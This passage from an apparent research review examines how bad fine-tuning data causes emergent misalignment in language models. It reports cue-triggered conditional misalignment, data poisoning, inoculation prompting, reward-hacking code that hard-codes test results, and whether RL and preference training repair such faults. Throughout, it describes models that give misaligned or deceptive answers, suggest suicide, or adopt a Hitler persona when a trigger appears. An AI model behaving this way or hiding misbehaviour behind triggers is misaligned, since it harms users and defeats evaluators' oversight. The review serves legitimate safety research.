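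A third team tried a different kind of good data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. All three teams fine-tuned GPT-4o, and on general questions they found:

| Source | Bad examples | Good examples | Lowest share with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 75% |
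| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Wrong code | Correct code | None up to 90% |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | 75% |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Subtly wrong legal advice | Correct legal advice | 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | General conversation | None up to 90% |

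The low figure for health may be partly due to the test. Ten of the 44 questions that Wang's team asked were about health, such as what to do about a hangover, so a model that had learned only to give bad health advice could still have scored as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper, proposes counting only behaviour outside the training subject, for roughly this reason. By contrast, the test of the finance and legal models probably missed harmful answers that they give only occasionally, because it took each model's answers at temperature zero.

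Adding good conversations to the insecure code greatly reduced GPT-4o's misalignment on these questions, perhaps because the questions look like conversation and not like code. Adding chat helped less with bad advice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated chat into bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best.

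### The number of bad examples and which ones they are

A 5% share of a 6,000-example set is 300 examples. If only the number of bad examples mattered, training on those 300 alone should have the same effect as training on them together with the 5,700 good ones.

A few hundred bad examples can be enough to change a model's general behaviour if it trains on nothing else. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from OpenAI's study, and about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the set, or 295 examples, had about the same effect on its own. In Wang's mixtures, however, GPT-4o scored zero for misalignment with 5% bad examples. The models and subjects differ, but the obvious explanation is that the good examples held the effect back.

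The misalignment rate also depended on which examples were used. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it made to the model's parameters with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Training on the most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% gave only 20%. Removing a random fifth of the full set made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

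The worst examples are hard to find by reading them. Influential answers tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a filter built for one model may remove the wrong examples for another.

For deliberate poisoning, the number of bad examples seems to matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters about equally, despite large differences in the amount of clean data. It reports the same pattern for poisoning during fine-tuning.

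### An internal sign of misalignment

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice, picked the thousand that had risen most, and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it.

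Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

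This directly supports the idea that a model treats faulty answers as evidence about their author. Fine-tuning can easily make thousands of bad answers more probable by strengthening a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining.

A score of 0% on the 44 questions is not good evidence that fine-tuning has changed nothing. When only 5% of the code or health answers were bad, the model still scored 0%, but its toxic persona feature was clearly more active. This increase may not be harmless, because the feature also rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained on code written to cheat its tests, which scored 0% on the same questions but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

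### Answers that people wrote

Nearly all of this bad data came from models that researchers had told to be wrong. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-4o on human data instead. Their three "bad" sets contained 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, and 1,876 questions and answers with other faults, such as a reference to a missing graph. For comparison, they used secure functions, good mathematics answers and other harmless human data.

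Some of the trained models gave misaligned answers, but mainly when they had also become incoherent. When the researchers excluded models that were incoherent more than 5% of the time, misalignment stayed below 1% for every set. Harmless human data caused much the same problem as faulty data. After training on ordinary Python functions, for example, one model advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning.

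The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so the cause was probably different. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the human datasets, often almost imperceptibly, training on the reworded versions caused less incoherence and misalignment. The team suspects that both problems came from training a heavily post-trained model on text unlike its own.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training was more fragile. Before this fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, often by suggesting suicide to someone with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human data raised that rate up to threefold, mostly because the model suggested suicide more often.

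This is the closest evidence on honest human mistakes, and it is fairly reassuring. Mathematics answers that a model had made wrong on purpose caused broad misalignment, but people's wrong answers did not do so in a coherent model. Perhaps honest mistakes look different from deliberate ones. But only two of the sets tested real errors, and neither contained the careless advice a labeller might give. The researchers don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious or the model has not yet been through reinforcement learning, which it normally hasn't in the first stage of training.

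### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues showed how a model can pass a test and still be misaligned. They built sets of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and all the other dishes were safe. Fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. After fine-tuning models on these sets, they asked each model eight general questions and a version of each question that mentioned fish or the sea.

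When 20% of the training examples were poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The main text reports a rate of zero on general questions for all the mixtures, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of these questions with only 10% poisonous recipes.

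GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to answer inside a Python string. With only 5% insecure code in the training data, it still gave some misaligned answers in this format.

A low average can therefore hide a high rate in one kind of use. If a fraction q of requests contains the cue, the overall rate is

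$$R = q\,r_{\text{cue}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the model misbehaves on 22.3% of requests with the cue and on none without it. If one request in a hundred has the cue, the overall rate is only 0.22%, but a company that puts every request into a code template similar to the cue would see 22.3%. If the test questions never include the cue, the measured rate will be zero no matter how many samples are taken.

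The SFT loss encourages this behaviour. When all the poison is in fish recipes, "poison the fish dishes" predicts the training answers much better than "poison one dish in five". In the same way, a model could learn to comply with anyone who says hello. More surprisingly, the cue brings out harm of every kind, not just bad recipes.

A model can learn to give misaligned answers only when a trigger is present, even without good examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

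For a developer, where the bad answers occur may therefore matter as much as how many there are. If a vendor that handles only one product submits bad work, the product's name or prompt format could become a cue for bad answers, whereas errors scattered across the dataset provide no such cue.

Conditional misalignment also makes it harder to tell whether a quick repair has worked. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure examples and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another. The model repaired with health advice, however, was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

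Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. GPT-4o then looked almost perfect in the standard test. When the coding prompt was included, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it but still a great improvement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which alternated training on bad and good examples, suggests that the misalignment and its repair may both be shallow, fragile effects of the most recent training data.

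### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers in the training data but changes the prompts. The developer adds an instruction to produce the flaw during fine-tuning, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two teams described the method under that name in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated prompts. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals.

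The team then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second contained answers that exploited a stated grading method, and the third contained harmless answers expressing odd tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar instruction that didn't mention the flaw had no such effect.

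Asking for bad code in the training prompt may limit the change in general behaviour because the SFT loss pushes the model less when an answer is already probable. Suppose a line of insecure code has a probability of 5% after a normal request and 80% after a request for bad code. Asking for bad code then cuts the push (1 − p, where p is the line's probability) from 0.95 to 0.2, so training is less likely to change the model's general character.

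Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a base model, which is closer to first-stage SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before fine-tuning, even though none of the fine-tuning answers were honest. When half the answers were honest, all four instructions had this effect.

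The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, where the training data always agreed with a correct user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that brings out the flaw most strongly before training, but this way of choosing failed with the base model, which didn't follow instructions. Training with such instructions on clean data did no significant harm to the target tasks, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

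The added instruction can also become a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with harmless instructions. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers, which it did not do in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

In another test, the training data mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Inoculation, which meant training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", almost eliminated this in most training runs. But when the test prompt included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters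 could also bring the persona back.

A similar problem weakens an earlier control experiment, in which GPT-4o stayed aligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Dubiński's team repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found that 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the test prompt resembled those teaching requests. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

Anthropic has started using inoculation to train its Claude models and reports that it reduces emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Those models learn by reinforcement from answers they write themselves, with their reasoning included, and both conditions seem to help. In Dubiński's tests with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training data, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written it. Including reasoning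 also lowered the rate for a DeepSeek model. Labellers' demonstrations usually have neither advantage, since the model didn't write them and they rarely include reasoning. Inoculation also requires the developer to know what the flaw is before asking for it, so it can't be used for mistakes that nobody has noticed.

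## Whether later training repairs a poor first stage

A mistake in the demonstrations matters to users only if it remains after later training, which should remove some of the faults that the SFT model learned from its labellers. How many it removes depends on how often the SFT model already behaves well and on whether the reward used in later training scores good behaviour above faulty behaviour.

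### How far a reward can move the SFT model

The best possible trade-off between earning reward and paying the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Each answer keeps its SFT probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the denominator rescales the results to sum to one.

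Suppose that answers to a prompt are either good or bad, that good ones score 2 points higher, and that β is 1. The odds of a good answer then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A bad habit found in 10% of the SFT model's answers falls to about 1.5% at the optimum, while a good behaviour found in only 0.1% rises to about 0.7%.

The odds change by the same factor in both cases, but the first model has almost lost its fault, while the second still almost never does what its developer wants. Later training therefore removes a common fault more easily than it creates a missing behaviour. A fault that appears in nearly every answer is also hard to remove, because training has to make the rare good answer common. This makes a mistake that all the labellers made harder to repair than scattered errors by a few, since it may leave hardly any good answers to build on.

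A β of 1 is a heavy penalty. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a gap of 2 points would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰, and even the 0.1% behaviour would appear in virtually every answer at the optimum. Training may stop far short of that optimum, because the model has to produce a behaviour before it can be rewarded for it. If the model writes eight answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one contains the 10% habit is 57%, but the chance for the 0.1% behaviour is only 0.8%.

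*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to a toy problem with 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. One model imitated the teacher. The other started from the student and moved to the optimum, with β at 0.1, for a reward learned from 500,000 comparisons between the student's own answers. This second model improved on the student but did worse than the imitator, because the comparisons contained hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. A smaller β would in theory have allowed more improvement, but the learned reward was imperfect, and a model that follows such a reward too closely exploits its errors.

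### Llama 2 and the worst annotations

Touvron and colleagues, who developed Llama 2 at Meta, gave the best-known argument that the preference stage repairs flaws left by SFT. They observed that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and that a model fine-tuned on their work learns the whole range, including the worst writing. They thought that people differ less when they compare two answers than when they write one. The reward model therefore quickly learns to give the worst kinds of answer low scores, and reinforcement learning makes those answers rarer. They also argued that annotators can recognise answers better than any they could write, much as people who can't paint can still judge a painting.

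Their evidence is a chart in which the worst answers gradually disappear over successive versions of the model. The later versions improved, but the team didn't train a second model without the poor annotations, so nobody knows whether some of the damage remained. They also claimed that SFT can't take a model beyond its best annotator, which is too strong, because two of the chess models outplayed everyone in their training data without any preference stage.

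The argument works best for obviously bad answers. Later training should soon remove rude or garbled answers, but it may not remove a plausible wrong date. When Meta's labellers called one answer significantly better than the other, the helpfulness reward model matched their choice 80.7% of the time. When they called the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched their choice 54.7% of the time, little better than chance. If labellers pick the better answer only 55% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.2, and with β at 1, a fault in 10% of answers would still appear in about 8% after training.

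Meta's first versions used rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and the developers fine-tune it on the one the reward model scores highest. This is SFT on the model's own selected answers. Suppose there are ten answers per prompt, the reward model always scores the best one highest, and the model learns to imitate the selected answers perfectly. A fault in 10% of answers almost disappears after one round, because it survives only where all ten answers share it. A good behaviour in 0.1% of answers rises to about 1% after the first round, 10% after the second and 63% after the third. Repeated rounds can therefore build up behaviour that a single round barely changes, provided the reward model scores that behaviour highly.

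Later rounds of training can also make a model lose abilities it learned in the first stage. The third version of Llama 2's chat model was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Until then, the team had trained each version only on answers from the one before. The team then included the best answers from all previous rounds and reported considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

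### Wrong arithmetic followed by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* directly tests whether later training repairs a poor first stage. The researchers started with OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. To make the errors realistic, they had sorted a similar model's failed attempts into six types, such as using the wrong operation, leaving out a step or introducing an unsupported number. A program then put one error into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. For example, in a problem about a class with six brown-eyed, black-haired students, the program changed the six to an eight, which changed the final answer from 18 to 24.

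They varied the type of error, its position (the first or last calculation), the share of damaged solutions (10% to 100%), and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. With one clean set for comparison, that made 361 training sets, each used to train one SFT model. Each model then went through reinforcement learning on the undamaged problems. It wrote eight answers to each question, a program checked them, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

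After SFT alone, accuracy fell steadily as the error share rose, from 43.61% with clean solutions to an average of 13.80% when every solution was damaged. (A question counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.) After reinforcement learning, the average was within half a point of the clean model's score at every error share. The researchers also tried a much smaller first stage, with three-line examples that each contained a single addition:

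| First stage | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| Damaged GSM8K solutions, average | about 60 |
| Eight short examples with correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | 69.30 |
| No SFT | 35.00 |

One damaged set left its SFT model with almost no correct answers, yet after later training no damaged set ended more than 1.83 points below the clean one. A model can score near zero and still have the ability to solve the problems, so later training may not have had to create missing behaviour, which ought to be hard. The most harmful sets, on average, were those with correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A model trained on them may only have to stop changing its last line, and a few rewarded successes can teach it to do so on every question. The later training was also long (40,000 steps) and its KL penalty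 was weak, so even very rare successes had many chances to occur.

The researchers conclude that a model learns form from SFT and reasoning during reinforcement learning. The comparison with no SFT supports the claim about form, though part of the gap may come from the scoring. They accepted a final answer only in an exact format, which a model without demonstrations has to find by trial and error. When each model had 32 attempts per question, the one without SFT reached 80.1%, and none of the others beat it by ten points or more.

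The 69.30% figure warrants more caution. It is eight points above the result for eight correct sums, and it's hard to see why false sums would teach a model more than true ones. The researchers don't mention repeating the runs, so chance is a likely reason. The broader pattern is more convincing, because nearly every set of short examples, right or wrong, led to a better final model than any of the 361 sets based on full solutions. The researchers suggest that heavy SFT on detailed solutions may make the model less likely to try other approaches.

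They also report that accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The models trained on the 360 damaged sets and the clean one all had similar final accuracy, so there was very little variation for accuracy after SFT to predict.

These conditions favour repair. The model is tiny by current standards, the task is school arithmetic, and the reward is exact. The later stage also supplied the correct answers that the demonstrations lacked, on questions from the same source as the test. Later training has no such set of correct answers when an assistant has learned to give careless medical advice. An arithmetic score also can't show whether other bad habits remained.

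### Whether the better SFT model stays ahead

A gap between two SFT models also shrank during reinforcement learning in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Nvidia's report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built seven SFT sets of increasing size, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and ran the same reinforcement learning on models trained with the fifth and seventh sets. On AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the model trained on the larger set led by 6.6 points after SFT and by 1.6 points after reinforcement learning.

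Liu and colleagues still conclude that a stronger SFT model gives a stronger final model. But the remaining lead of 1.6 points could well be chance, since each score averages 64 attempts and has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The way they ran the reinforcement learning mattered at least as much. In one stage, sampling answers at a temperature of 0.85 led to a score of 67.6%, compared with 64.6% at 0.6, where the model explored too little, and 65.3% at 1.0. They had also removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the final model close to the first-stage model.

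A larger study found that the first stage has a more lasting effect, but that scores after that stage often don't predict it well. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, SFT scores explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

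Repeated training on the same examples can raise a model's score after SFT without raising its score after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving over four passes of SFT, but passes beyond the second did not raise its score after reinforcement learning. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, repeated SFT produced a much higher score before reinforcement learning and a lower one after it. Some repetition was still useful. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

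Solution length mattered too. Mistral learned fastest from the shortest solutions, which were closest to what it would have written itself, but it ended up well behind models trained on a random selection. Several of the methods for choosing demonstrations also favour text close to what the model would write, so their advantage after SFT may shrink or reverse once reinforcement learning begins.

Kang and colleagues found a better predictor in pass@64, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in 64 attempts. If its chance of success on a question is p, then

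$$\text{pass@}64 = 1 - (1-p)^{64}$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once over the repeated attempts this measure uses. The measure therefore reflects good answers that are rare but present, which reinforcement learning can make common. Across different selections of SFT data, ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with final scores, while this measure reached 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral.

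Loss on held-out demonstrations was also a good predictor of how much a model would improve in reinforcement learning, when the models had trained on the same kind of data. Models whose held-out loss had risen sharply improved less. In InstructGPT and LIMA, by contrast, answers got better while held-out loss got worse. Both findings can be true, because a model that has become too confident in one way of answering may write that answer well but produce few alternatives for reinforcement learning to select from.

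These two studies varied the number, length and repetition of examples, but didn't deliberately add errors. Their results are consistent with the corrupted-arithmetic experiment if the success of later training depends on which answers the SFT model can still produce. Training on wrong sums made the model less accurate, but it could still produce correct answers. Sixteen passes over a few excellent demonstrations might make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of answers it produces.

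Whether the first stage is worthwhile can also depend on the base model. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams, with a reward built from 38 automatic quality measures. SFT on the task was indispensable for Llama 3.1 8B but largely redundant for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose final diagrams captured the meaning of the descriptions less well with SFT than without it. Both models had already had general instruction training, so the result concerns an extra, task-specific stage of SFT.

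### When a model judges the answers

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, so developers rely on judgements of quality. Sharma and colleagues studied the case where a strong language model makes those judgements. They used ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with answers written by GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned several base models on a tenth of the prompts, then trained them with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers to the remaining prompts.

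For most base models, adding a preference stage in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points compared with SFT alone on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results with Claude as teacher and judge were similar.

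The preference stage made up for a weaker first stage, and nearly all of its benefit came from doing so. A developer who could get better demonstrations would have gained little from it. The same model judged the answers in training and in the final test, which should have favoured the preference stage, but it still didn't perform better. However, GPT-3.5's answers were weaker than GPT-4's but not deliberately wrong, and a preference for GPT-4's style could explain some of the improvement.

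The amount of repair also depended on the base model. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's judgements, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether Llama's own answers were too poor to learn from. They trained Llama on comparisons between Mistral 7B's answers instead, and its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral still reached 68.5% when trained on comparisons between Llama's answers, close to the 71.1% it reached with its own.

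### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

SFT can only copy an answer, but a comparison also shows what makes it better than another. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether that difference is enough when both answers are poor. They took a public set of preference pairs and removed every answer from a model about as strong as, or stronger than, the smaller of the two Llama models they wanted to train. Then they either fine-tuned the Llama models on the preferred answers or used DPO on the pairs. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

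| Model | Before | After SFT on the weak answers | After DPO on weak over weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Using the preferred answers as demonstrations lowered the larger model's score by nearly eight points, but using the same answers in a comparison did no harm and may have helped slightly.

A deliberately silly experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. The 3-billion-parameter model normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three sections were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. It had learned to write more sections, but not when to stop. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and using three sections in both answers hardly changed it.

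Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each input x a probability p of having the label 1. Learning from one label y moves the model's parameters in the direction (y − p)x. For a pair with preferred label y₁ and rejected label y₂, the direction is

$$(y_1 - p)\,x - (y_2 - p)\,x = (y_1 - y_2)\,x$$

When two teachers supply the labels, the step is zero if they agree, even if both are wrong. If they disagree, the better teacher is right more often than the other, so the steps point in the right direction on average. The student can therefore surpass both teachers. The proof requires conditions, chiefly that the difference between the teachers' errors doesn't reinforce the student's existing errors.

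The practical test used the Tulu 3 recipe, whose 8-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO on the recipe's own pairs, with answers from much larger models and judgements by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues instead took the preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, assuming that the larger model's answer was always better. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. The average still rose to 59.3 when the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below the SFT model.

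Using better preferred and rejected answers did not always improve the model. Training made the SFT model worse when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the preferred answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one supplied the rejected answers. The researchers suspect that the SFT model learned to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

Labellers who write mediocre answers may therefore do more good by ranking such answers than by writing more of them. Ranking is less likely to fix faults that the SFT model shows all the time. If every demonstration had the same flaw, both answers in a pair that the SFT model wrote will probably have it too, so the difference between them can't correct it. The experiments also started with sound models, and nobody tried using the pairs to restore the 8-billion-parameter Llama that had dropped to 56.1.

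### Human demonstrations followed by human comparisons

None of these experiments trains a model on corrupted human demonstrations and then on human preference judgements, which is the situation that most concerns a developer with careless labellers. The corrupted-arithmetic study used an automatic checker instead of human judgements, and the preference studies used weak answers from models, without deliberately added errors.

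A direct test would need two SFT models, one trained on sound demonstrations and the other on demonstrations with realistic mistakes for the same prompts. Each model would then train on the same number of new comparisons between its own answers. An existing set of comparisons between a well-trained model's answers wouldn't work, because it might include good behaviour that the model trained on flawed demonstrations never produces.

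There is reason to expect later training to repair more when people write the demonstrations than when a strong model does. Sharma and colleagues point out that writing a detailed, well-informed answer to every prompt is hard work, and that labellers may lack the incentive or the knowledge to do it, though they may still prefer such an answer when they see one. Human demonstrations therefore leave more room for improvement than GPT-4's did, and the researchers warn against concluding from their results that SFT is enough when people supply the data.

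Faults that appear only with certain prompts are harder to repair, because the preference stage can correct only faults that occur during its training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,144 prompts. If a careless vendor had written the demonstrations for one product, and that product supplied one prompt in a thousand, a single pass would include about 31 of its prompts. With one answer to each and a fault in 10% of those answers, the reward model would have about three faulty answers to mark down. It would also have to detect the fault after training on 33,207 prompts, of which perhaps 33 came from that product.

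## How labeller disagreement affects the preference stage

The labellers who compare answers also make mistakes and disagree. Random mistakes weaken the learned reward but don't change which answer it ranks first, so a developer can make up for them with more comparisons. Lasting differences between labellers are harder to handle, because an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which can't reflect the preferences of two groups that want different things.

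### How comparisons become scores

The formula that InstructGPT used for comparisons is called the Bradley-Terry model. If a share p of labellers prefers y₁ to y₂, the lead in score that fits their choices is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An 80% preference therefore gives y₁ a lead of 1.39 points.

Now suppose that slips and lapses of attention reverse each label with probability ε. A label favours y₁ if the labeller preferred it and made no slip, or preferred y₂ and did slip, so the share of labels for y₁ becomes

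$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If a quarter of the labels flip, an 80% preference shows up in the data as 65%, and the better answer's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.62. The better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. At exactly half, the labels contain no information, and above half the order reverses.

Flipped labels shrink large leads the most. When a quarter of labels flip, a pair on which 99% of labellers would agree has its true lead fall from 4.60 points to 1.07, while a pair on which 60% would agree has its lead fall from 0.41 to 0.20. The first lead drops from eleven times the second to about five times, so a dangerous answer stands out less from a slightly clumsy one.

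Smaller leads also weaken later training. If the KL penalty's β is 1, a fault that appears in 10% of the SFT model's answers would fall to 2.7% with a lead of 1.39, but only to 5.6% with a lead of 0.62. The developer can compensate by lowering β, but this also increases the influence of every other error in the reward.

### How often labellers agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group of labellers who produced none of the training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. If every disagreement came from independent errors at the same rate ε, two labellers would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and 72.6% agreement would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong. The true error rate could be much lower if labellers had different preferences, or higher if they shared a misconception.

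Later estimates of disagreement and noise are often higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had four crowd workers compare each of 500 pairs of answers. The fourth worker agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the 321,600 human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection are noisy.

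An estimate of label noise depends on what counts as the right label. In HH-RLHF, labellers judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A refusal can rightly win under one instruction and lose under the other, so some apparent noise in the combined set may come from labellers who did what Anthropic asked.

### Ratings that conflict with rankings

The form of the question also affects the result. Bansal and colleagues had one group of 13 workers rate single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 say which of two answers was better or call them equal. They then turned the ratings into rankings and compared the two. The results conflicted in 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of those by GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

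The ratings and rankings matched in 40.6% of comparisons. Different people gave them, so a mismatch doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of comparisons, and in another 45%, one produced a tie and the other a winner. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one about two-thirds of the time, which is close to the agreement among the workers who ranked answers. The overall match is still poor, because two unrelated sets of judgements with the same numbers of wins and ties would have matched about 33% of the time by chance.

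Pairs of answers tended to be closer in quality when ratings and direct comparisons picked different winners. The ratings in those pairs differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 where both methods picked the same winner. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that people rate dense answers higher but put accuracy first when they compare. In the example they discuss, however, a dense answer won the comparison and lost points in the ratings.

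A developer could reach different conclusions about the same two reward models depending on whether people rate or rank the answers the models select. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model. When people ranked the selected answers against a reference model's, the rankings-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one.

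### Adding noise on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the damage from wrong labels. They fine-tuned one copy of a 770-million-parameter T5 model on summaries and another on helpful dialogue. Each copy wrote eight answers per prompt, which the researchers grouped into pairs. A much larger model, trained on human comparisons, supplied the correct labels. The researchers then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained the small model with DPO, and used the larger model to judge how often the small model's new answers beat the ones it gave before DPO.

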